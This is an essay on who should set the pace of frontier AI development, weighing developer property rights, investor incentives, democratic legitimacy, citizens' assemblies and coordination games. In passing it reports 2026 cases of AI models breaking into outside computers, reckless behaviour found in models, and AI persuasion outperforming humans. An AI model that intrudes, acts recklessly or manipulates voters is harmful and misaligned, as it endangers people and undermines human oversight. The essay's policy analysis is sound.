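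If both speed and delay required everyone's consent, every pace would be forbidden. So refusing consent can't settle the question alone, and both sides owe a justification to the people who lose. The patient's death gives her a strong claim against a pause that lasts longer than the safety work needs, or that continues only because nobody has the authority to end it, but a weaker claim against a one-year delay with a definite purpose. To rule out that delay, developers would have to show that it would cut the risk by less than about 0.38 percentage points, or that AI would save many more people than the calculation assumes. Price and Häggström both put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, and so far no developer has met it.

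## What developers and investors may claim

Developers might answer that they have nothing to prove, because the decision is theirs. In November 2026 Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei said that no one had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. A columnist for Townhall, a conservative American site, quoted the exchange and replied that no one should have elected them. The columnist thinks voters should choose who governs but leave private companies to decide what to build.

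### Ownership and contract

An AI company owns its models, rents chips from willing suppliers, hires people who choose to work there and sells to customers who choose to buy. If everyone involved has agreed, it is hard to see whose permission the company still needs. Neighbours who dislike how fast a bakery is growing can't vote to halve its output, and most people would think it unjust if they could.

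But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and ownership doesn't normally include a right to endanger others. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré's 1961 list of the standard elements of ownership included a duty not to use the thing harmfully. Robert Nozick, one of the strongest defenders of property rights, agreed. He wrote that owning a knife allows him to leave it where he likes, but not in someone else's chest. The rules that make the knife his also make the other person's body her own, so he can't use them to justify stabbing her.

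Courts have long held people liable for dangerous things that escape from their land. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords made him pay although he had not been careless himself, because a person who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it at his own risk. Judges may decide that a swarm of AI agents is too unlike a reservoir for this rule to apply, but a developer who relies on property rights still has to accept the duties that come with them.

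Ownership gives developers a good answer to people who simply dislike AI. The same answer works for the translator in Nairobi if she has lost only her clients, whom she never owned, but not if the model puts her life at risk.

### Freedom to build without asking

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Otherwise, society can deal with problems as they appear. He reasoned that nobody can foresee most uses of an invention, so officials who must approve it in advance will block many benefits that the public never learns it has lost.

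In a column for The Blaze (2026), James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center applies the same idea to Amodei's proposals. He wants companies to answer for concrete failures, not for a committee's fears. He recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because of worries about fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive and did no great damage. Czerniawski thinks companies can fix the faults behind the break-ins of 2026, such as test environments that wrongly gave models access to the internet. In his view, Amodei is free to slow down but should have to persuade everyone else to do the same.

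GPT-2 is a fair reason not to believe every alarm, but a much weaker reason to dismiss warnings about models that can break into other organisations' computers. OpenAI lost little by waiting a few months to release it. Czerniawski also concedes that Anthropic found reckless behaviour in the models themselves, which is harder to fix than a network setting.

Thierer's rule makes an exception for serious harm, so he and the advocates of a slower pace disagree mainly about whether critics must prove a product dangerous or developers must prove it safe. He puts the burden on critics, which is sensible for most products, since people can delete a phone app that turns out badly. It is much less sensible for a product whose first serious failure could kill a great many people, because holding the developer accountable afterward would come too late.

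Freedom of inquiry has a similar limit. A virologist may ask any question about smallpox and publish most of the answers, but only two laboratories in the world may keep the virus. Training a very capable model and letting it act on the internet is closer to growing the virus than to asking questions about it. Much AI research, however, consists of theory and small experiments, which a slower pace at the frontier would not affect.

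McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, defends private companies for another reason. He argues that if "we" controlled AI, officials would do the controlling, for reasons of their own. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. McGarry follows Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century writer on American democracy, in thinking that independent associations protect citizens from the state. For McGarry, even a profit-seeking business can do this if it is strong enough to refuse an order.

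This is probably the best argument for keeping AI in private hands, but it is a weaker argument against limiting the pace of development. A waiting period that applied equally to every developer would give officials much less power to punish a disobedient one than they used against Anthropic in February. Officials would have more of that power if they could approve or block each model separately, so McGarry's worry is a good reason to prefer general rules to case-by-case permission.

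### What insiders know

Developers see new models months before anyone else. They know which tests a model failed, how closely they can monitor it and how long a repair would take. Outsiders who schedule the next training run without this knowledge could easily delay harmless work or approve something dangerous.

That gives developers a strong claim to be heard. But some of the best-informed insiders worry about the pace. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

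Insiders also have money at stake in what they report. Lawfare, a site on law and security, advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views but remain sceptical, since Anthropic's soaring value might affect his analysis. Even an honest expert has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should take.

### Money at risk

Investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each in November (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). They will lose money if the company fails, so they have a reason to watch it carefully. It also seems unfair for people who risked no money to make decisions that could wipe out investors' savings.

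But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the company does damage that it can't pay for, other people bear the rest. Suppose a project has a 0.9 chance of paying its investors 50 and a 0.1 chance of costing society 1,000, of which the investors bear only 20.

- *Investors* expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = +43.
- *Everyone else* expects −0.1 × 980 = −98.
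- *Everyone together*, investors included, expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55.

The investors would go ahead even though the project is bad. They would do so as long as the chance of disaster was below about 71%, but the project is worthwhile for everyone together only if that chance is below about 4.8%.

Investors would also choose the wrong pace. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 but reduce the investors' profit from 50 to 45. Their expected net gain would fall from 43 to 41.75, so they would rather not wait, even though waiting would reduce everyone else's expected loss from 98 to 49.

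These numbers are invented, and they leave out any benefit to customers. If success were also worth more than about 61 to customers, the project would be good for society as a whole. But the investors would have backed it either way, because their expected profit doesn't depend on whether customers gain that much.

The law could narrow the gap by requiring companies to buy insurance. An insurer that covered the other 980 would charge at least 98, which is more than the project could earn, so investors would drop the project or make it safer. But insurance, like any form of compensation, is no help against extinction. Investors would die too, which gives each of them a reason to be careful, but that reason reflects only the loss of their own life, not everyone else's.

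Developers and investors can also leave more easily than the people they endanger, such as the translator, who cannot escape her risk by selling shares. A frightened shareholder can sell in seconds, and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

### The market as a vote

The Townhall columnist calls the free market "a different form of democracy." Entrepreneurs learn from it whether people want what they make, and they gain from useful risks and lose from bad ones. This kind of voting has some advantages over elections. It happens every day, and two customers who want different things can both get them, whereas the losers of an election have to live with the winner's choice. By this measure Anthropic is very popular. Moran reports that its revenue for the first nine months of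 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier.

However, people vote in this market with money. A firm that spends $1 million a month on AI counts for as much as 50,000 people who pay $20 each, and someone who buys nothing doesn't count at all. Losses to people outside the sale, like the 980 in the example, don't affect the price. Customers can also value a product without approving of the pace, like the graphic designer who keeps her chatbot.

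The same columnist concedes that democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches." If setting the pace of frontier AI is a form of power, then democracy also belongs in deciding who sets that pace and within what limits.

### When private decisions become public power

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, think it is plainly undemocratic for a few companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) on their own authority. They define AGI as a system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median human. Their case rests on an argument that can be set out like this:

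1. People who shape the basic terms of everyone's life exercise public power, even if they hold no office.
2. Public power needs authorisation from the public.
3. A few companies are shaping those terms by deciding whether and how fast to build AGI.
4. The public hasn't authorised them to do so.
5. So these companies should not make those decisions alone.

Some AI companies invite public views on how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but say it doesn't give the public control, because the companies still decide which subjects are open to suggestions. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. If the public decides it wants AGI, Lazar and Pascal would like a publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones.

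The first premise is too broad. Cars and electricity changed everyone's life, and McGarry compares AI to both, but few people think Henry Ford needed a mandate. One difference is that cars spread over decades, and towns and states made rules for them along the way. Another is that hundreds of firms made cars, so no small group decided how fast they spread. The premise is more plausible if it covers only changes that people can't avoid and that a few decision-makers control.

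The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) supports part of the argument. Anderson says that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when those who take the orders have no say in it. By this definition, most employers run private governments. An AI company governs its engineers but gives no orders to the translator, so Anderson's view gives staff a clearer claim than it gives the public. To include the translator, Lazar and Pascal also need the idea that someone can hold power over her by changing the world she has to live in.

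McGarry uses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to argue that companies should be free to resist the state. But the company was trying to settle how the American military may use AI on American citizens, a decision that people in a democracy usually expect a legislature to make.

Defenders of the companies reply that competition and law already constrain them. A developer that overcharges or sells an unreliable model will lose customers to its rivals. But competition also pushes developers to move faster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Czerniawski's advice to slow down if you want to is therefore less helpful than it sounds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's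 stock-market filing that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, so competition evidently leaves room for a pause of several weeks.

The law is a better check, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If the coalition wins, developers will have a strong reason to be more careful. But such cases can take years, and developers now release several models a year.

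The companies could also deny the third premise by arguing that no single company controls the pace, since none can slow the industry down alone. This is partly right, and it makes the argument weaker against a company acting alone but much stronger against companies acting together. If five developers agreed on a yearly limit, they would be deciding for everyone and could no longer attribute the pace to competition. An industry pact on pace therefore needs public authorisation more than competition does, even if the pact is safer.

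### Judges in their own case

When companies set their own pace, they profit from the decision. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, and that the company was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

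Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept supervisors because governments require them to and can impose heavy fines. Pay is also a problem, because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors, but if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for a job at the company they are evaluating. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before it collapsed.

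Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomes a slowdown but suspects the industry may be trying to forestall regulation. She argues that companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide "how much risk our societies should accept." She says people would have less reason to distrust a pause if the government itself called for it.

Writers who favour free markets make the same accusation, but they want less regulation, whereas Karpf and Ramos want the government to take it over. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety rules to generic-drug approval procedures written by the makers of the expensive originals. Czerniawski adds that large firms can absorb the costs of compliance more easily than new competitors can.

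Amodei's conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check what he says about the danger and decide what to do about it, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. The people who check need powers that the company can't withdraw.

One way the companies have answered the charge of bad faith is to ask for outside control. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on pacing. Amodei's proposed law would bind Anthropic along with its rivals. This is a good answer, although a company that helps write the rules can still shape them in its favour.

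The other reply is a promise, which Amodei made on the day Anthropic listed its shares. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." His mention of politics is understandable after the quarrel with the Pentagon. But voters who want a slower or faster pace also exert political pressure, so the promise leaves the decision with Anthropic.

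### Owners and staff

The people who own AI companies and the people who build the models don't always want the same thing. In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,200 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the world to be able to slow down if it has to, but as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they do not ask for a pause.

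Amodei signed, as did several other founders of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was not a revolt against management. Many ordinary employees also hold shares. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody would leave on their own.

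The statement is good evidence that many insiders feel trapped by competition, and it weakens any claim that developers as a group want to be left alone to build. It doesn't show what most staff think, because people chose whether to sign.

Staff also have a claim under Anderson's argument, since they take the company's orders. They have some power too, because a lab can't train a model if its researchers leave. But the public didn't choose them any more than it chose the investors, so they can't accept a danger on the translator's behalf, though they can warn her about it.

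### What charters and trusts oblige anyone to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. The directors of an ordinary company must serve its interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

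The duty is easy to satisfy. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that such a company must report on its progress at least once every two years, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. Directors are safe from liability if they make an informed and disinterested decision that considers all three interests. Only shareholders can sue them for neglecting the public benefit, and only if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. At Anthropic's opening price, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. Anthropic presumably materially affects the translator, so its directors must give her interests some weight, but she can't sue them if they don't.

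Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is supposed to choose a majority of the board, but it can't do so alone. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, the trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes in that election. The trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on that committee.

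| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The five trustees | Elect and remove three directors, and nominate a fourth | Dismiss the chief executive or order a pause |
| The seven founders | Decide most shareholder votes, including the election of three directors | Choose the trust's three directors by themselves |
| Public investors | Share the remaining votes, and sue if they hold enough stock | Outvote the founders |
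| Other people the models affect | Nothing under the charter | Vote or sue |

Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic, in its filing, calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." That is a claim to special knowledge and good character. It also fits oddly with the argument from money at risk, because the share that gives the founders their majority pays them nothing, and the people who put up the $81 billion got a minority of the votes.

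These arrangements make it easier for Anthropic to slow down if its leaders want to. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose. A shareholder who lost money because of a delay would struggle to win a lawsuit. But if the founders wanted to go faster, the charter would give outsiders almost no way to stop them.

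OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security issues, where CNA reports that the board must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. A restructuring in October 2025 also gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the company at the time, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

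Lazar and Pascal doubt that any such structure can hold, because they expect the people who have invested billions to set the agenda in the end. Their example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back in charge within five days.

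## Whether the public knows enough, and what citizens' assemblies add

If Congress took the decision about pace away from the companies and tied it to public opinion, developers could still object that the public doesn't understand the decision. Few voters could say whether six more weeks of security work would make a model's weights harder to steal, and about half of American adults say they know little about AI.

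The philosopher Jason Brennan gives the best-known general version of this objection in *Against Democracy* (2016). He defends epistocracy, which means rule, or extra political power, for people who know more. He wrote about elections, not AI, but his argument carries over to the pace of frontier development:

1. People have a right that nobody makes high-stakes decisions about them incompetently.
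2. How fast companies build frontier AI is a high-stakes decision.
3. Most of the public lacks the knowledge to make it competently.
4. So the public's wishes should not bind developers.

Brennan supports the first premise with the example of a jury. If jurors slept through the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his face, he could fairly demand a new trial. Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs the people it governs in the same way. He thinks voters are ignorant because they have little reason to learn, not because they are stupid. One vote almost never changes an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying policy. The remedies he considers include an exam for voters, extra votes for people who pass it, and a council of experts who could veto laws but not make them.

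Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that developers should be in charge. Developers know more than the public, but they still have a conflict of interest.

The objection that the public knows too little is a serious reason not to give an uninformed majority a veto over a training run, but a poor reason not to hear people, because those who can't judge the run can still say what they are afraid of losing.

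### Knowledge and authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replied to arguments like Brennan's. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide what he eats.

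He thinks that power over others must be justifiable in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Any method of picking out the wise would fail this test. If university graduates got extra votes, for example, other people could reasonably suspect that graduates share unmeasured biases that might outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. An exam on machine learning would have the same problem, since many of those who passed would work in the industry or hope to.

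Brennan answers that he needs only the claim that incompetence takes authority away, not the stronger claim that knowledge confers it. A drunk surgeon, for example, must not operate, whoever takes over. This is a good answer, and Estlund can't easily dismiss it, because he thinks a democracy must do better than chance at making good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a government could toss a coin. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how often a majority of ordinary people gets things right.

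### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked on this problem in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer, and each has a 0.55 chance of being right. On average, 55 or 56 of them will vote correctly, and a majority needs only 51. The majority is therefore wrong only when unusually many people make mistakes, and it is right about 84% of the time. If each person has only a 0.45 chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

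| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.51 | 58% | 74% |
| 0.55 | 84% | over 99.9% |

Both sides can use this table, because nobody knows which row describes the public on AI. Defenders of democracy can point out that a large crowd of barely competent people is almost always right, and Brennan can point to the top row, where adding voters makes the result worse.

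The theorem also assumes that voters are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But voters who watch the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the news about AI is sound three times out of four, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right when it is sound and a 40% chance when it is misleading. The average voter is still right 55% of the time, but a majority of 101 voters is right only about 74% of the time. Even with a million voters, this rises only to 75%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong whenever the news is misleading.

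### AI as a source of shared mistakes

People increasingly get their information from a few chatbots, which makes this problem worse. A preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

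A donation is a single small act, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot could change what a whole country thinks about the pace of AI. But even a small effect on each person could matter. If a popular chatbot lowered each voter's chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.45, a majority vote among 101 people would be right 16% of the time instead of 84%. The companies that own the chatbots also have a large stake in what people conclude about pace.

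An earlier experiment by Hackenburg's team, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, suggests the effect could be harmful. The AI systems persuaded mostly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months. Whether such conversations spread mistakes or correct them, a poll taken after a year of them would be much weaker evidence of what people think for themselves.

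### Why a mixed group may beat a panel of experts

Hélène Landemore defends the competence of ordinary people in another way. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a group's judgement depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. She builds on the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places.

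Page also gives a formula in which the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a fault in a model will take 7 months to repair. Three experts with the same training all guess 4 months, and three citizens guess 2, 6 and 10.

- *Experts:* the average squared error is 9 and the spread is 0, so the group's squared error is 9.
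- *Citizens:* the average squared error is about 11.7 and the spread is about 10.7, so the group's squared error is 1.

The average citizen does worse than the average expert, but the citizens' joint guess of 6 months is much closer. Landemore concludes that it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample when that would be too many people, because nobody can predict which ways of thinking the next problem will require.

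The example works because some of the citizens guess too high and others too low. If all three had read the same alarming article and guessed 20 months, their errors would not cancel out. Hong and Page's result also requires every member to have some ability at the problem, and three people who know nothing about software might do no better than guessing at random. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result proves much less than its users claim. The argument from diversity therefore supports adding lay people to a group that can learn about the subject, but not replacing engineers with them when the question is how long a repair takes.

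### How big the risk is, and whether to take it

How long the repair will take is a question of fact, but whether everyone should wait for it is a value judgement. So is how much of the larger danger to accept, and for what benefit. The size of that danger is still a question of fact, even if nobody can measure it well.

Suppose a delay would be sure to prevent a disaster that might otherwise happen. One person thinks the disaster would be 50 times as bad as the delay, so she wants the delay if the chance of disaster is above 2%. Another cares more about the medicines he would have to wait for and thinks the disaster would be only 10 times as bad, so he wants the delay only if the chance is above 10%. If every expert agrees that the chance is 5%, these two still disagree about whether to delay, and a computer scientist has no special knowledge that could settle their disagreement.

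This answers much of the competence objection. The third premise is true of estimating the size of the risk, but it is far less plausible for the judgement of value, where the public's lack of technical knowledge matters less. Condorcet's theorem also doesn't apply to that judgement in the same way, unless there is a single correct trade-off between safety and speed.

Dividing the work like this is harder when experts disagree, because whoever chooses between their estimates nearly makes the decision, as with votes weighted by stake. Experts also make value judgements in their work, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, because they must decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a model passes all 100 of an evaluator's tests. A model that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. If the evaluator calls the model safe, she has decided that the evidence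 is strong enough despite that chance.

Tests may also reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results get less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents. An expert who turns such results into one number has to make assumptions that the public never sees.

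Experts can also have conflicts of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes two laws that California passed in September, one on standards for independent evaluators and one creating a register of them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they check. Karpf has a similar worry about embedded evaluators.

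The distinction is still useful despite these problems. Experts can report a range instead of one number, explain what would change their minds and declare who pays them. People who will live with the result can then decide how cautious to be within that range. Many would probably welcome this arrangement. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to deal with AI guardrails. However, people can trust experts' advice without agreeing to obey it.

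### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small part of the public several days to consider such a judgement. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into what organisers do before, during and after the meetings. For an assembly on the pace of AI, the steps might look like this:

1. *Lot.* Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people. From those who accept, a second lottery picks roughly 100 to 150 who match the population in age, sex, region and education, and perhaps in their opinion of AI. Members usually receive a payment, so that people with low incomes can afford to come.
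2. *Evidence.* Over several weekends, engineers, doctors, union officials, company staff and critics of the industry explain their views. Members question them and can ask for other witnesses.
3. *Small groups.* Members discuss what they heard at tables of eight or so. A trained facilitator makes sure that the loudest person doesn't take over, and the groups change between sessions.
4. *Recommendation.* The assembly drafts proposals and votes on each one. It might recommend, for instance, that companies wait 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor.
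5. *Response.* The government or other body that called the assembly adopts each proposal or explains publicly why it won't.

A group chosen by lottery won't match the public exactly. If 64% of a country thinks AI is moving too fast, a random group of 100 will usually include between 55 and 73 people who agree. Organisers can correct for that by picking members partly on their opinions. Most people also turn down the invitation, which is harder to correct for because those who give up several weekends to discuss AI may differ from those who don't in ways no one recorded. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters, as the exchange in DemocracySpot's *How representative is it really* (2023) shows.

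Critics also object that an assembly disbands when it has finished. The essay *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should pay more attention to enduring publics. A trade union or a patients' group can keep pressing a minister for years, but an assembly's members may never meet again, so someone else has to defend their recommendations.

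### Does deliberation change minds?

In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters to Dallas for a long weekend of discussion called America in One Room. They asked the voters the same questions before and after. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Views in a control group that stayed home changed much less, so the weekend probably caused most of the change.

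Changes this large are a reason not to treat a raw poll as the public's final view on AI. They don't show whether deliberation would lead people to favor a faster or slower pace. They also don't prove that people's views improved, because a slanted briefing could change minds just as quickly. Fishkin's team had advisers from both sides check the materials, and any assembly on AI would need to do the same.

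Several panels have already discussed AI. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends and wrote down what they wanted from AI in Europe. Online forums can be much larger. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small groups in 2022, and that two later forums on generative AI had more than 1,000 participants each. Meta ran those three forums, and participants had no power over its decisions. None of these panels focused on how fast companies should train new models, so they show that ordinary people can discuss AI in an organised way, but not what they would decide about its pace.

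### From Cambridge to the Global Assembly

A lay group once reviewed a decision about the pace of dangerous research. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease, while others thought the fear absurd. The city council held two heated hearings and imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a review board of local residents. The board included a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, and none of its members did recombinant DNA research.

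Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the board, describes in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how it educated itself. The members listened to scientists for more than 100 hours and had the two sides question each other in a kind of mock trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with stricter safeguards than the national guidelines required. The council made their recommendation law in February, about seven months after the first moratorium.

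The Cambridge case shows that lay people can handle a technical risk and won't always say no. The board asked what safeguards would make the remaining danger acceptable, which is a value judgement informed by facts, and didn't try to settle the science by itself. But its success depended on conditions that are hard to reproduce for AI. The city had legal power over the laboratories, the scientists were nearby, and no foreign rival was likely to win a decisive lead in seven months. The city manager also chose the members, so the case doesn't show how well a board chosen by lottery would do.

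The 2021 Global Assembly is the closest thing to a worldwide citizens' assembly. A computer lottery picked 100 places around the world, with more in densely populated areas. Local organisations recruited several people near each one, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched humanity in age, sex, education and opinions on climate change. They met online for 68 hours alongside COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, by two advocates of such bodies, reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the assembly.

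The organisers showed that a global lottery is practical, but pauses for interpretation reduced the time members had for discussion, and English speakers had easier access to information. The assembly also had no formal role at the conference, so governments could ignore it.

### Landemore and Tang's worldwide assembly

Landemore wrote her September 2026 proposal for a worldwide assembly with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. They first explain why companies and governments that say they want to slow down keep going. They see two linked races, one between American companies and one between Washington and Beijing. In their view, American companies and officials use the race with China to excuse the race at home, because any domestic limit seems to give China the lead.

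Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Many people see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to his post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he chases the hare only if he expects somebody else to leave. The stag stands for a frontier paced slowly enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

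Some invented payoffs show how the game works. The numbers are what one country gets, and the other country faces the same choice.

| | The other country paces | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country paces | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Pacing is better if the other country is sure to pace (4 against 3), and racing is better if it is sure to race (2 against 0). If the chance that it will pace is *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Each country has to be fairly confident that the other will pace, but neither needs a world government to force it.

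The more rivals there are, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will pace. Suppose five rivals each have a 90% chance of pacing, and a single defector spoils the result. The chance that all five will pace is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which isn't enough. Each rival would need about a 92% chance of pacing.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance: a way for each side to verify whether the others are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that mirrors the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

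### Is it really a stag hunt?

The analysis depends on a lead being worth less than a shared slowdown. President Trump doesn't seem to think it is. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A witness couldn't help then, because a country would race even if it knew for certain that its rival would pace.

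Landemore and Tang would reply that winning the race might be disastrous for everyone, including the winner. Suppose winning is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint when *q* is above 20%. A government that puts the risk above 20% is therefore in a stag hunt, while one that puts it lower is in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game it is depends partly on beliefs about the risk, and these differ. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated.

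Amodei's position fits the stag hunt better. He would let democratic countries slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, like a hunter who wants the stag but doubts his companions. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception, since the company waited without any assurance from its rivals.

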